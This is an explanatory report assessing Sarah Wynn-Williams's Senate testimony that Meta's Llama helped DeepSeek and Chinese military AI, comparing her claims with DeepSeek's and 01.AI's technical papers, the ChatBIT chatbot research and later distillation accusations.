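# Sarah Wynn-Williams's claim that Meta's Llama models helped DeepSeek and other Chinese AI

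## What Wynn-Williams told the Senate about Llama and China

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on public policy at Facebook (now Meta) from 2011 to 2017. On 9 April 2025 she testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee about the company's attempts to enter the Chinese market. Most of her testimony concerned censorship tools and user data, but she also said that Llama, Meta's family of AI language models, had contributed significantly to Chinese AI such as DeepSeek, and that China was developing military AI that relied on Llama. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had startled the American technology industry a few months earlier with a model that could compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost.

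Four weeks before the hearing, Wynn-Williams had published *Careless People*, a memoir of her time at Facebook. Meta then obtained an arbitrator's order barring her from promoting the book or criticising the company, but she testified anyway.

### Llama, weights and open release

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, using its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Customers then see only the answers, and the company can cut off anyone it distrusts. Meta released the first version of Llama in 2023 and has let outsiders download the weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further without telling Meta. The licence includes an acceptable use policy that forbids military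 use, among other things, but Meta has no technical means of recalling a copy.

At the hearing, Wynn-Williams and the senators called Llama "open source". "Open-weight" is more exact, because Meta publishes the weights under a licence that restricts their use.

A Chinese laboratory can download Llama without dealing with Meta. The claim that Llama helped a Chinese developer is therefore a different accusation from the claim that Meta gave AI technology to the Chinese government, and proving one would not prove the other. "Helped" could also mean several things. A developer might train Llama's weights further on a smaller, specialised set of data (fine-tuning). It might copy only the architecture, the published design of the network, and train its own weights from scratch. Or it might train a separate model on text that Llama produces (distillation). How much the developer relies on Meta's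 work varies greatly between these cases, and Wynn-Williams never told the senators which she meant.

### Her statements under oath

*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces the hearing with light edits. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, swore Wynn-Williams in before she spoke. She read her prepared statement almost word for word, so it is sworn testimony, as are her answers to questions.

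In that statement Wynn-Williams wrote that Llama "has contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek". The sentence ends a paragraph about the size of Meta's business in China. She cited no source for the claim and did not describe what DeepSeek had taken from Llama. When she told the senators "I have the documents" a few lines earlier, she was talking about censorship and user data.

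Wynn-Williams also described briefings that she said Meta began giving to the Chinese Communist Party in 2015. She wrote that a "straight line" connects the briefings with "recent revelations" about military AI that China was building on Llama. She did not specify which revelations she meant. Reuters had reported in November 2024 on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use that Chinese researchers had built on Llama.

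Wynn-Williams made two more statements about Llama during questioning. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the full committee, asked whether Meta was currently giving the Chinese government access to AI technology. She did not answer yes or no. She told him it was "well reported" that Chinese researchers had used Llama "for AI weapons", and that Llama was "part of what powers DeepSeek". Both statements were about outsiders using a published model, which did not address whether Meta itself was giving the government access.

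Hawley later asked her, in a single question, whether Llama had something to do with DeepSeek and whether Meta's sharing of information with Chinese officials had helped lead to it. She replied that it had "been widely reported" that DeepSeek's model was "in part based on" Llama. She thus answered only the first part, and relied on press reports to do so. Before asking, Hawley had also mistakenly described Meta as briefing Chinese officials "on this model", meaning Llama. The briefings she had described began eight years before Llama existed, but she did not correct him.

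Her wording changed during the morning. One model can contribute to another through ideas in a published paper, but "part of what powers DeepSeek" suggests that the Chinese product contains some piece of Llama. "AI weapons" is also a stronger claim than "AI models for military use," the phrase in her prepared text. She testified under oath, but swearing that something has been widely reported attests only that the reports exist. Other evidence has to establish whether they are accurate.

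Wynn-Williams made an even broader claim to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who complained that technology companies invoke China whenever Congress tries to regulate them. Wynn-Williams replied that Meta was "the company that's done the most to help China gain a technological advantage", but she didn't compare it with any other company.

### What she could know at first hand

In *Complaint*, the federal lawsuit she later filed against Meta, Wynn-Williams (2026) says she worked at Facebook from 5 July 2011 until it fired her on 24 August 2017. Meta released the first Llama model more than five years later. She therefore had no first-hand knowledge of how the company built Llama, how it decided to publish the weights, or what it knew about Chinese users of them, and she did not suggest to the senators that anyone inside had told her. However, in 2022 she ran Frontier Technology, an initiative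 of the Australian Minderoo Foundation on the effects of AI on society, so she was an informed reader of the news about Llama and DeepSeek. She more or less presented herself as one by citing press reports in both of her answers.

The briefings did begin while she worked at the company, but her view of them was limited. According to the lawsuit, she took charge of China policy only in January 2017, on a temporary assignment from her superior Joel Kaplan. She told the senators that Facebook restricted its China project, code-named Project Aldrin, to staff who needed to know, but she never told them whether she had attended a briefing about AI. Her knowledge of 2015 and 2016 may come largely from internal documents from the time, which could well be better evidence than a ten-year-old memory.

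Wynn-Williams gave some specific details about the briefings. When Grassley asked why an American company would want to help China outcompete American firms, she said Facebook treated its technical expertise as part of a "value proposition" to the Party. She said its staff wrote that with Facebook's help China would no longer have to rely on companies like Cisco or IBM. The offers, she said, included advice on building more efficient data centres and help for engineers who wanted to understand technology such as photo tagging. She told Hawley that people at every level took part in meetings, from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and his deputy Sheryl Sandberg down to ordinary engineers, on topics including facial recognition, live video, photo tagging and internet infrastructure. She also mentioned the Open Compute Project, a Facebook project that had five Chinese companies as members.

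Her statement that the briefings covered AI is plausible, because the topics she listed include facial recognition and photo tagging, which are forms of AI. Both are image technologies, though, and her list includes no language models.

Senators pressed her for more about AI, but she gave them little. Grassley asked what information and technology Meta had provided. She spoke of the talent Meta employed and called the extent of the help "a really great area for your investigation". Hawley asked whether Facebook had briefed Party members on AI, and she said yes. When he asked whether this had happened once or regularly, she again suggested that the committee investigate, although she had just told him that briefings in general took place regularly. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked whether Facebook had shared its AI models and facial recognition with Chinese security officials.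 She replied with a remark about Zuckerberg wrapping himself in the American flag.

There is even less evidence that Facebook briefed the Chinese military. Grassley said in his opening remarks that Facebook had briefed both the Party and the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, on AI software, attributing this to Wynn-Williams's disclosures. In her own testimony under oath, she mentioned only the Party and its officials. If the military was briefed, that would matter for her claim of a "straight line" to military AI.

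Wynn-Williams offered several times to hand over documents, including the papers in which Facebook staff had set out the value proposition. Her prepared statement quotes one internal phrase, about helping China "increase global influence and promote the China Dream". The phrase supports her account of how Facebook courted Beijing but does not mention AI. The internal Facebook messages that Hawley displayed or read out during the hearing concerned a Chinese dissident's Facebook account, censorship tools, user data and advertising aimed at vulnerable users. None dealt with a briefing on AI. The public record supports only that a former director with access to internal papers has sworn that such briefings took place.

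### Her argument about Meta's motive

Hawley asked Wynn-Williams why Facebook would want to help China with AI. She began with the years she had witnessed, saying that China was then trying to build up its own technology companies and that it was valuable for the country to have some of the world's brightest minds explain how the technology worked. She had told Hawley earlier in the hearing that Facebook would get access to a lucrative market in return.

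She then told Hawley that AI companies now disagree about whether open or closed models should prevail, and that national security is one of the considerations. A company that has bet on open models has to persuade Washington that they are good for the United States. A powerful Chinese rival helps it do so, she said, because the company can then argue that America must win and present itself as the American open option. Hawley concluded that if DeepSeek, also an open model, became the main rival to the American ones, Llama would become more important as the only major American open model. Wynn-Williams agreed that this would put Meta "in a very strong position" in what she called a winner-takes-all situation.

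This reasoning about incentives is coherent, but she introduced it with "in some ways you could say" and cited no document, meeting or conversation in which anyone at Meta had considered such a plan. A company can profit from an event it did nothing to cause. Meta also had an incentive not to help, since a strong open model from China competes with Llama for the same users, who can download either. The argument also does not explain the 2015 briefings, when Meta had no open language model to defend. Her own explanation, that Meta wanted to do business in China, is enough for those years.

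### Meta's response and the later inquiries

On the day of the hearing, a Meta spokesperson called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*. The spokesperson added that Zuckerberg's interest in offering services in China had been public for over a decade, and that "we do not operate our services in China today".

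Meta's statement, as quoted, doesn't mention DeepSeek, Llama or the briefings. CBS News added a comment on Llama that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone had made in 2024, before DeepSeek became widely known. Meta did not specify which claims it meant by "riddled with false claims", though the phrase could be read as a denial of everything Wynn-Williams had said. More than a year later, it used nearly the same words about her book in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026). Meta's silence on DeepSeek is not an admission, since her opening statement made a dozen accusations and this one took up a single sentence.

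Senators Hawley and Grassley each announced a full investigation. Blumenthal had already opened an inquiry with Republican Senator Ron Johnson through the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and they had demanded documents from Meta about its operations in China. The day after the hearing, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg and asked him to testify. In June 2026 Wynn-Williams said the Senate's investigation was continuing, but the next hearing she mentioned was about social media's effects on users and families. None of these inquiries is known to have produced findings about Llama or the AI briefings.

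Her complaints to federal agencies add little on AI. In April 2024 she submitted a 78-page report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to her lawsuit, it covered sexual assault, the Chinese government's access to user data, the removal of American accounts at Beijing's request and false testimony to Congress. That summary does not mention AI, and she filed the report before the news about ChatBIT and before DeepSeek's breakthrough. She also filed a complaint with the Justice Department in March 2025, but the lawsuit does not describe what that complaint contained about China. The lawsuit's chapter on Facebook and China covers censorship and user data, not AI briefings or Llama. Since she is suing over her severance agreement and her right to speak, that omission is only weak evidence against her claim.

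The arbitration order affects the AI claims more directly. It dates from 12 March 2025 and rests on the severance agreement she signed in 2017. The order bars her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental" comments about Meta's products, including Llama, even if she believes the comments are true. On 31 March the arbitrator refused to lift the order and suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with US or European legislators, because they might repeat her statements in public. Nine days later she was offering senators documents and private follow-up. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the agreement.

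She still speaks about AI and digital warfare in general terms. In March 2026 a second arbitrator confirmed to her that she could, as long as she leaves out Meta and her book. In August 2026 she asked a federal judge in California to throw out the order, while Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* recounts that she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November and still could not discuss her experience at Facebook. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, described her as under the order on 4 December. While the order stands, she risks a penalty if she publicly defends what she told the Senate about Llama or publishes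 the papers on the briefings.

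## What DeepSeek and other Chinese companies took from Llama

Wynn-Williams did not specify how Llama had helped DeepSeek. Fine-tuning Llama's weights would have saved the company the most, because it could have skipped pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Copying the architecture would have saved only design work. Besides these two routes and distillation, Meta could have helped less directly, through the methods and software it had published. DeepSeek could also have worked faster because it had a rival to catch up with, though few people would count that as a contribution by Meta.

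DeepSeek has published its models' weights and long technical papers about them, so outsiders can check most of these possibilities. Distillation is the hardest to check because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

### Weights

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the model that startled the American technology industry. R1 reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had released a month earlier. The researchers gave the base model mathematics and programming problems, sampled 16 answers to each, and reinforced the correct ones. An experimental version trained only in this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

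R1's weights are therefore V3's weights after further training. DeepSeek says in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it pretrained V3 itself, on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. V3 has 671 billion parameters (weights) and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and reports a total of 2.788 million chip hours.

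At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which led to headlines about a top model built for under $6 million. The figure covers only the final training run and, DeepSeek states, excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, since it counts only chip rental. R1's additional training cost another $294,000, calculated the same way. If Llama saved DeepSeek money, it probably did so mostly in the earlier research, by letting DeepSeek skip experiments Meta had already run.

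So low a number might suggest that DeepSeek took a shortcut and started from someone else's weights. The programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, pointed out that Meta had needed 30.84 million chip hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many, on a similar amount of text. But a rough calculation accounts for the gap. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six arithmetic operations per token for every parameter in use:

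- V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The second number is also about eleven times the first. The companies used different chips and software, so the close match is partly luck. Still, V3's training hours are about what one would expect for a model of its design trained from scratch.

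All this rests on DeepSeek's own account of its training. The published model supports that account, because V3's network differs so much from Llama's that Llama's weights would not fit into it without extensive conversion, and DeepSeek reports no such conversion. Chinese researchers have reused Llama's weights in other models, such as the military chatbot ChatBIT, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek did so for V3 or R1.

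### Architecture

Llama's influence on DeepSeek is clearest in DeepSeek's first general language model, released in November 2023 in versions with 7 and 67 billion parameters. The pseudonymous blogger 152334h summed up the model as "LLaMA-like" in *DeepSeek Core Readings 1*, a set of notes on DeepSeek's paper about it.

Llama is a transformer, a type of network that dates from 2017 and underlies nearly all language models. Its layers alternate between attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on the first version, Meta's researchers listed their main changes to the original transformer and credited other people for every one of them:

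- They normalised the numbers going into each part of a layer, which makes training more stable. GPT-3 had done this before, and the formula came from Zhang and Sennrich in 2019.
- In the feed-forward blocks they used a function called SwiGLU, which Shazeer had introduced in 2020 and Google had used in its PaLM model.
- They marked the position of each token with rotary embeddings, which Su and colleagues had introduced in 2021.

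Meta's own contribution was to choose this combination and show that it worked well in models anyone could study, which can save a newcomer a good deal of trial and error. But 152334h calls the design "LLaMA/Noam", giving half the credit to Noam Shazeer, the inventor of SwiGLU.

DeepSeek did the rest of the work on its first model itself. According to 152334h, it built its own vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, trained on 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text, and used its own training software. It also set the initial weights randomly by a standard method, which a developer starting from Llama's weights would have no reason to do.

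In 2024 DeepSeek changed the design substantially, beginning with its second model, V2. One change reduced the memory the model needs while writing. In every layer, a model stores a "key" and a "value" for each earlier token, two lists of numbers that the attention mechanism uses repeatedly. These lists take up a lot of memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model stored eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, or 16 lists. V2 compresses them into one shorter list and reconstructs them when needed, a technique called multi-head latent attention. According to the formula in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), the compressed list is four times as long as a single key, and V2 stores another half a key's length for the token's position. V2 therefore stores the equivalent of four and a half lists per token in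 each layer, compared with 16 in the earlier model.

The other change was a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole of each feed-forward block. DeepSeek divided most of these blocks into many small networks, called experts, and added a router that picks a few of them for each token. V3's router picks eight, according to *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025), and some shared experts also process every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Mixtures of experts existed before DeepSeek, but its engineers made the experts smaller and more numerous than in earlier systems.

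V3 is still a transformer and uses a modified form of rotary embeddings. Mohanty notes that R1 has the same architecture as V3. Llama's influence on DeepSeek's designs was therefore strong in 2023 but slight by the time of R1. Much of what the two model families still had in common by then came from work older than either.

### Methods and tools

DeepSeek did use some of Meta's other research in V3. A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. During V3's training, DeepSeek also made it predict tokens further ahead, which helps a model learn more from the same text. DeepSeek found that this improved V3's performance on most tests. Guo and colleagues credit the technique, called multi-token prediction, to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta.

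DeepSeek also depends on PyTorch, a free neural network library that Facebook's researchers created and much of the AI industry now uses. The commands DeepSeek published for running R1 use it.

These are real contributions from Meta to DeepSeek, and they are better documented than anything Wynn-Williams mentioned to the senators. But neither is Llama, and DeepSeek could have used both even if Meta had never released Llama's weights.

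### The Llama models that carry DeepSeek's name

DeepSeek did build two models directly on Llama's weights. Alongside R1, it released six smaller models made by distillation. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned existing open-weight models on about 800,000 training samples. R1 had generated three quarters of these samples during its own training, as worked solutions to reasoning problems. Four of the smaller models were based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

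The larger Llama version solved 70.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers. Llama already had a general command of language, and it learned to reason by training on R1's solutions.

DeepSeek used R1's solutions to improve Llama's reasoning in these two models, so neither could have been used to build R1. DeepSeek did gain two more models that run on modest hardware and further evidence that its distillation method worked. It could have gained most of that without Llama, since it got similar results with Qwen. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on the same competition, slightly more than the Llama version twice its size.

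The two distilled models may also explain the press reports that Wynn-Williams cited to Hawley without identifying them. A journalist could correctly describe DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and a reader could easily think this meant R1. Descriptions of DeepSeek's first model as Llama-like could have led to the same mistake. Her statement that Llama is "part of what powers DeepSeek" is true of the two distilled models but not of R1.

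### Training on closed models' answers

There is more evidence that DeepSeek learned from closed American models, whose makers keep the weights private. Some of it comes from DeepSeek itself. Guo and colleagues write that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no AI-generated text added. But they found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they concede that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They deny deliberately including OpenAI's output in the last phase of pretraining. These statements cover only pretraining, not the fine-tuning that followed.

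American companies and officials say that DeepSeek deliberately trained on the output of American models. OpenAI said in January 2025, a few days after R1 came out, that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect conversations with its model Claude and train on them.

That September, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling leading American models, according to Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) lists six companies, including Alibaba, that allegedly used millions of exchanges with American models. Anthropic separately attributed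 such campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), these disclosures do not quantify how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China were less cautious, finding in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees released the report on 20 November under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

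OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, so they have an interest in accusing it, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records on which such accusations depend. The 2026 accusations may also concern models later than R1, the one Wynn-Williams was talking about. Still, several companies and agencies have made specific claims, and DeepSeek admits to some exposure to OpenAI's answers. DeepSeek has not admitted to training on Llama's outputs, and no one has specifically accused it of doing so.

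That silence is weaker evidence than it would be with Claude, because Anthropic can see who uses its model and how much. DeepSeek could download Llama and generate any amount of text on its own machines without Meta being able to tell. But it had less reason to do this with Llama. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed the other open models and roughly matched the best closed ones, so a closed model would have been the better source of training text.

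If the accusations are right, American AI did help DeepSeek, but the help came mainly from companies that had kept their weights secret.

### Competition with Llama

Llama also gave DeepSeek a model to compete with. DeepSeek reported that its first 67-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 2 70B in mathematics and programming. Guo and colleagues describe V3 as designed to rival leading models like GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so OpenAI contributed as much as Meta did in this respect.

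Competitive pressure now comes mostly from the Chinese models. In April 2025, Wynn-Williams agreed with Hawley that DeepSeek's rise would leave Meta in a very strong position as the American open option. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and a second congressional committee found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance the market demands.

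### 01.AI's Yi

Wynn-Williams's written statement was about Chinese advances in AI "like DeepSeek", so her claim also covers other companies. It fits 01.AI better than DeepSeek, whose first model resembled Llama in design, because 01.AI worked from Llama's code as well. In its paper *Yi* (2024), 01.AI states that the code of its Yi models "is based on LLaMA's implementation".

01.AI lists three modifications, and they are small:

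- Both Yi models, with 6 and 34 billion parameters, save memory by letting groups of attention heads share one key and one value. Meta had already done this in Llama 2, but only in the largest version.
- 01.AI made the feed-forward blocks narrower, at 8/3 of the width of the rest of the network instead of four times. Meta had used two thirds of four times the width in the first Llama, which is the same number.
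- It adjusted the rotary embeddings so that the models could handle texts of up to 200,000 tokens.

The second item is therefore not a change from Llama, and the first applies to smaller models something Meta had already done in a large one. Yi's architecture is almost the same as Llama's.

01.AI reports that it pretrained both Yi models from scratch, rather than starting from Llama's weights, on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, with its own vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. It attributes Yi's performance primarily to its work on the data, which included filtering web pages for quality and removing duplicates. This is the company's own account, but it has published Yi's weights, so anyone can compare them with Llama's.

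Llama contributed significantly to Yi by giving 01.AI a tested design and working code for free. It is harder to say how much this helped. 01.AI's engineers assumed that a standard architecture is good enough if the data is good enough, so by their own reasoning, what they borrowed mattered less than the data. They also had alternatives, since they trace the design back through GPT-3 to the original transformer and name two other Chinese model families, Baichuan and Qwen, that followed the same approach.

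## The Chinese military chatbot built on Llama

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at People's Liberation Army institutes, had turned a Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. The article, Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, relied mainly on a Chinese paper from June 2024. Wynn-Williams was almost certainly referring to this story when she told the Senate about "recent revelations". The evidence for Llama's role is much stronger for ChatBIT than for DeepSeek's R1, because ChatBIT's own developers write that they fine-tuned a Llama model.

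### What the researchers built

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions on military subjects, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue collected from the internet. They wanted to help analysts who work with open-source intelligence, which comes from public material such as news sites, and argued that existing language models invent too many facts for this work.

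Two of the six authors, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, work at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Three others are at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably explain the chatbot's name, and one is at Minzu University. The paper's only listed funding is a grant from Beijing's natural science foundation. ChatBIT therefore looks more like a university project with military co-authors than a PLA programme, although the Beijing Institute of Technology also does a lot of defence research.

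The researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Pomfret and Pang found no sign in the paper that the PLA had put it into service and could not confirm its capabilities. Neither China's defence ministry nor the researchers answered their questions.

Accounts differ on which Llama the team used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 and say Meta released it in February 2023, though another version of the Reuters text has only "an earlier Llama 13B". RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July. Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) also confuses the two. It links the model to Llama 2 but describes one that Meta trained on one trillion tokens and introduced in its February paper, details that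 fit only the first version. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", the first version's name and spelling, so they almost certainly used that version, which was 20 months old when the story broke.

### The 90% figure

According to Pomfret and Pang, ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4. The 90% figure applies to those other models, not to ChatBIT. Cheung traces it to Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American university researchers had also made by fine-tuning Llama. The comparison with GPT-4 is wrong even for Vicuna, because its developers had claimed about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

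Pomfret and Pang add that the Chinese researchers did not explain how they defined performance. But the researchers' abstract lists four standard scores, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, which measure how many words and word sequences a model's answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 1.6 to 3.2 points on these scores, which normally run to 100.

These scores are a weak measure of accuracy, since an answer with one wrong date can still share most of its words with the correct one. Fine-tuning on military dialogues also teaches a model how such answers are usually phrased, which can raise the scores even if the model learns no new facts. Cheung gives a more informative example, in which ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. But the researchers chose that example, and Vicuna was not specialised for military questions.

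### How much of ChatBIT came from Llama

The paper's abstract gives the number of dialogue records but not their length. Suppose that each contains 500 tokens, enough for a question and a fairly full answer:

- ChatBIT's data: 100,000 × 500 = 50 million tokens
- Llama's pretraining data: 1 trillion tokens
- Ratio: 1 to 20,000, or 0.005%

Even if every record had been 2,048 tokens long, the most the first Llama could read at once, the ratio would still be about 1 to 5,000. Meta reported using about 135,000 chip hours to pretrain the 13-billion-parameter model. At the same speed, one pass through 50 million tokens would take about seven chip hours.

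Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, made a similar point to Reuters. She called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. This is a fair argument that ChatBIT was no great advance, but a small dataset can change a model's behaviour considerably. DeepSeek, for example, used about 800,000 samples to teach Llama models to reason at length.

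However, Pineau's argument implies that ChatBIT got nearly all its general ability from Meta's Llama. Its developers did not have to teach it grammar, general knowledge or how to follow a question, because Llama had already been trained in these. Wynn-Williams was right on the narrow point that a Chinese military model relied on Llama.

The researchers had alternatives, though. By June 2024 several Chinese companies had published model weights, including 01.AI with its Yi models. These models would have had an advantage in Chinese because Llama, as Cheung notes, had little Chinese training data. Llama saved the team the cost of pretraining, but any of these models would have done the same.

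### Electronic warfare and policing

Pomfret and Pang found two other Chinese uses of Llama. In one, two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker with ties to the PLA, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Cheung explains that in their simulation, Llama chose the general settings for jamming an enemy's radar, and a second program, trained by trial and error, adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. The combination raised the reward score by about 25 to 31%. That score measures success in a simulated fight by the researchers' own criteria, so we can't infer from it how well a real aircraft would do.

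The other paper was about "intelligence policing", the use of Llama to process large amounts of data and support police decisions. Cheung lists tasks such as summarising incident reports and classifying events, and says researchers were studying the approach in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. He also found that researchers at the arms maker Norinco were exploring using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

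Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. The papers support this. He also concluded that adapted Llama models "are improving the country's national defense capabilities", which goes beyond the evidence, since it consists of papers, demonstrations and simulations.

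William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubted that anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar" because he thought Chinese and American scientists collaborated too closely. If he is right, withholding Llama would have slowed this research only a little.

### The ban on military use

Meta's terms forbid using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and violated the acceptable use policy. But nothing in the weights enforces the ban, and Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". Meta would have to discover a breach and then win a case against an arm of the Chinese state, and even winning would not delete the copies. The outside world knows about ChatBIT only because its developers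 published a paper.

Meta at first gave the weights of this model, the original Llama, only to researchers who applied for them, but someone leaked them online within about a week.

Companies that keep their weights private have more control, but the PLA has still used their models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which describe distillation from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. One PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks.

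The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests* quotes an X post by another Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, who called the role of "a single and outdated version" of an American open model irrelevant. He argued that China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States, and that its companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

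"Outdated" is accurate for ChatBIT, but "single" leaves out the work at AVIC and Norinco, where researchers used Llama 2. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, shared some of Stone's scepticism about ChatBIT's impact but pointed out that politicians found the story relevant. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it as a reason for export controls on American AI.

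### Testing the "straight line"

To show that her "straight line" is causal, Wynn-Williams would need evidence that something from Facebook's briefings of Chinese officials reached the people who built ChatBIT, and that they could not easily have obtained it elsewhere. Attendance lists that include staff from the Academy of Military Science would be a start, as would messages in which Facebook engineers advised those staff.

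No public evidence shows that Meta directly helped the team build the chatbot. The team needed Llama's weights, dialogue records and a fine-tuning method, all of which were available online. The transformer, the architecture Llama uses, appeared two years after Meta's briefings to Chinese officials began. Gizmodo wrote in November 2024 that there was no evidence or indication of Meta having "any direct hand" in the PLA's use of Llama. Wynn-Williams supplied none when she testified five months later.

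The briefings may still have helped indirectly, by teaching Chinese engineers or persuading officials that AI deserved funding. That is plausible, but nearly impossible to separate from everything else Chinese researchers learned from abroad in those years. Wynn-Williams may also have meant that Meta was careless about China in both episodes. Some people would find that a reasonable criticism, but it would not make the briefings a cause of ChatBIT.

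Wynn-Williams's phrase "AI weapons" does not fit ChatBIT, which answers questions about public information. It fits the AVIC work better, since jamming radar is part of combat, but the researchers described a simulation. Her milder phrase, "AI models for military use", is accurate for both.

### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

PLA researchers remained interested in Llama after the Reuters story appeared. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, examined Chinese military patent applications. In December 2024, six weeks after the story, the institute of ChatBIT co-author Geng Guotong applied for a patent on a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application lists Geng as the first inventor and mentions Llama alongside Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology had already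 named Llama 2 and Code Llama, Meta's programming model, in an October 2024 application on processing satellite images.

DeepSeek's breakthrough then changed what the PLA wanted to buy. By late May 2025 Haver had counted over 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement records, some of them in the same documents, and far fewer to Qwen. The earliest reference to DeepSeek dated from February. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a newspaper report from March that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models for non-combat work. The shift to Chinese models was therefore under way when Wynn-Williams testified in April.

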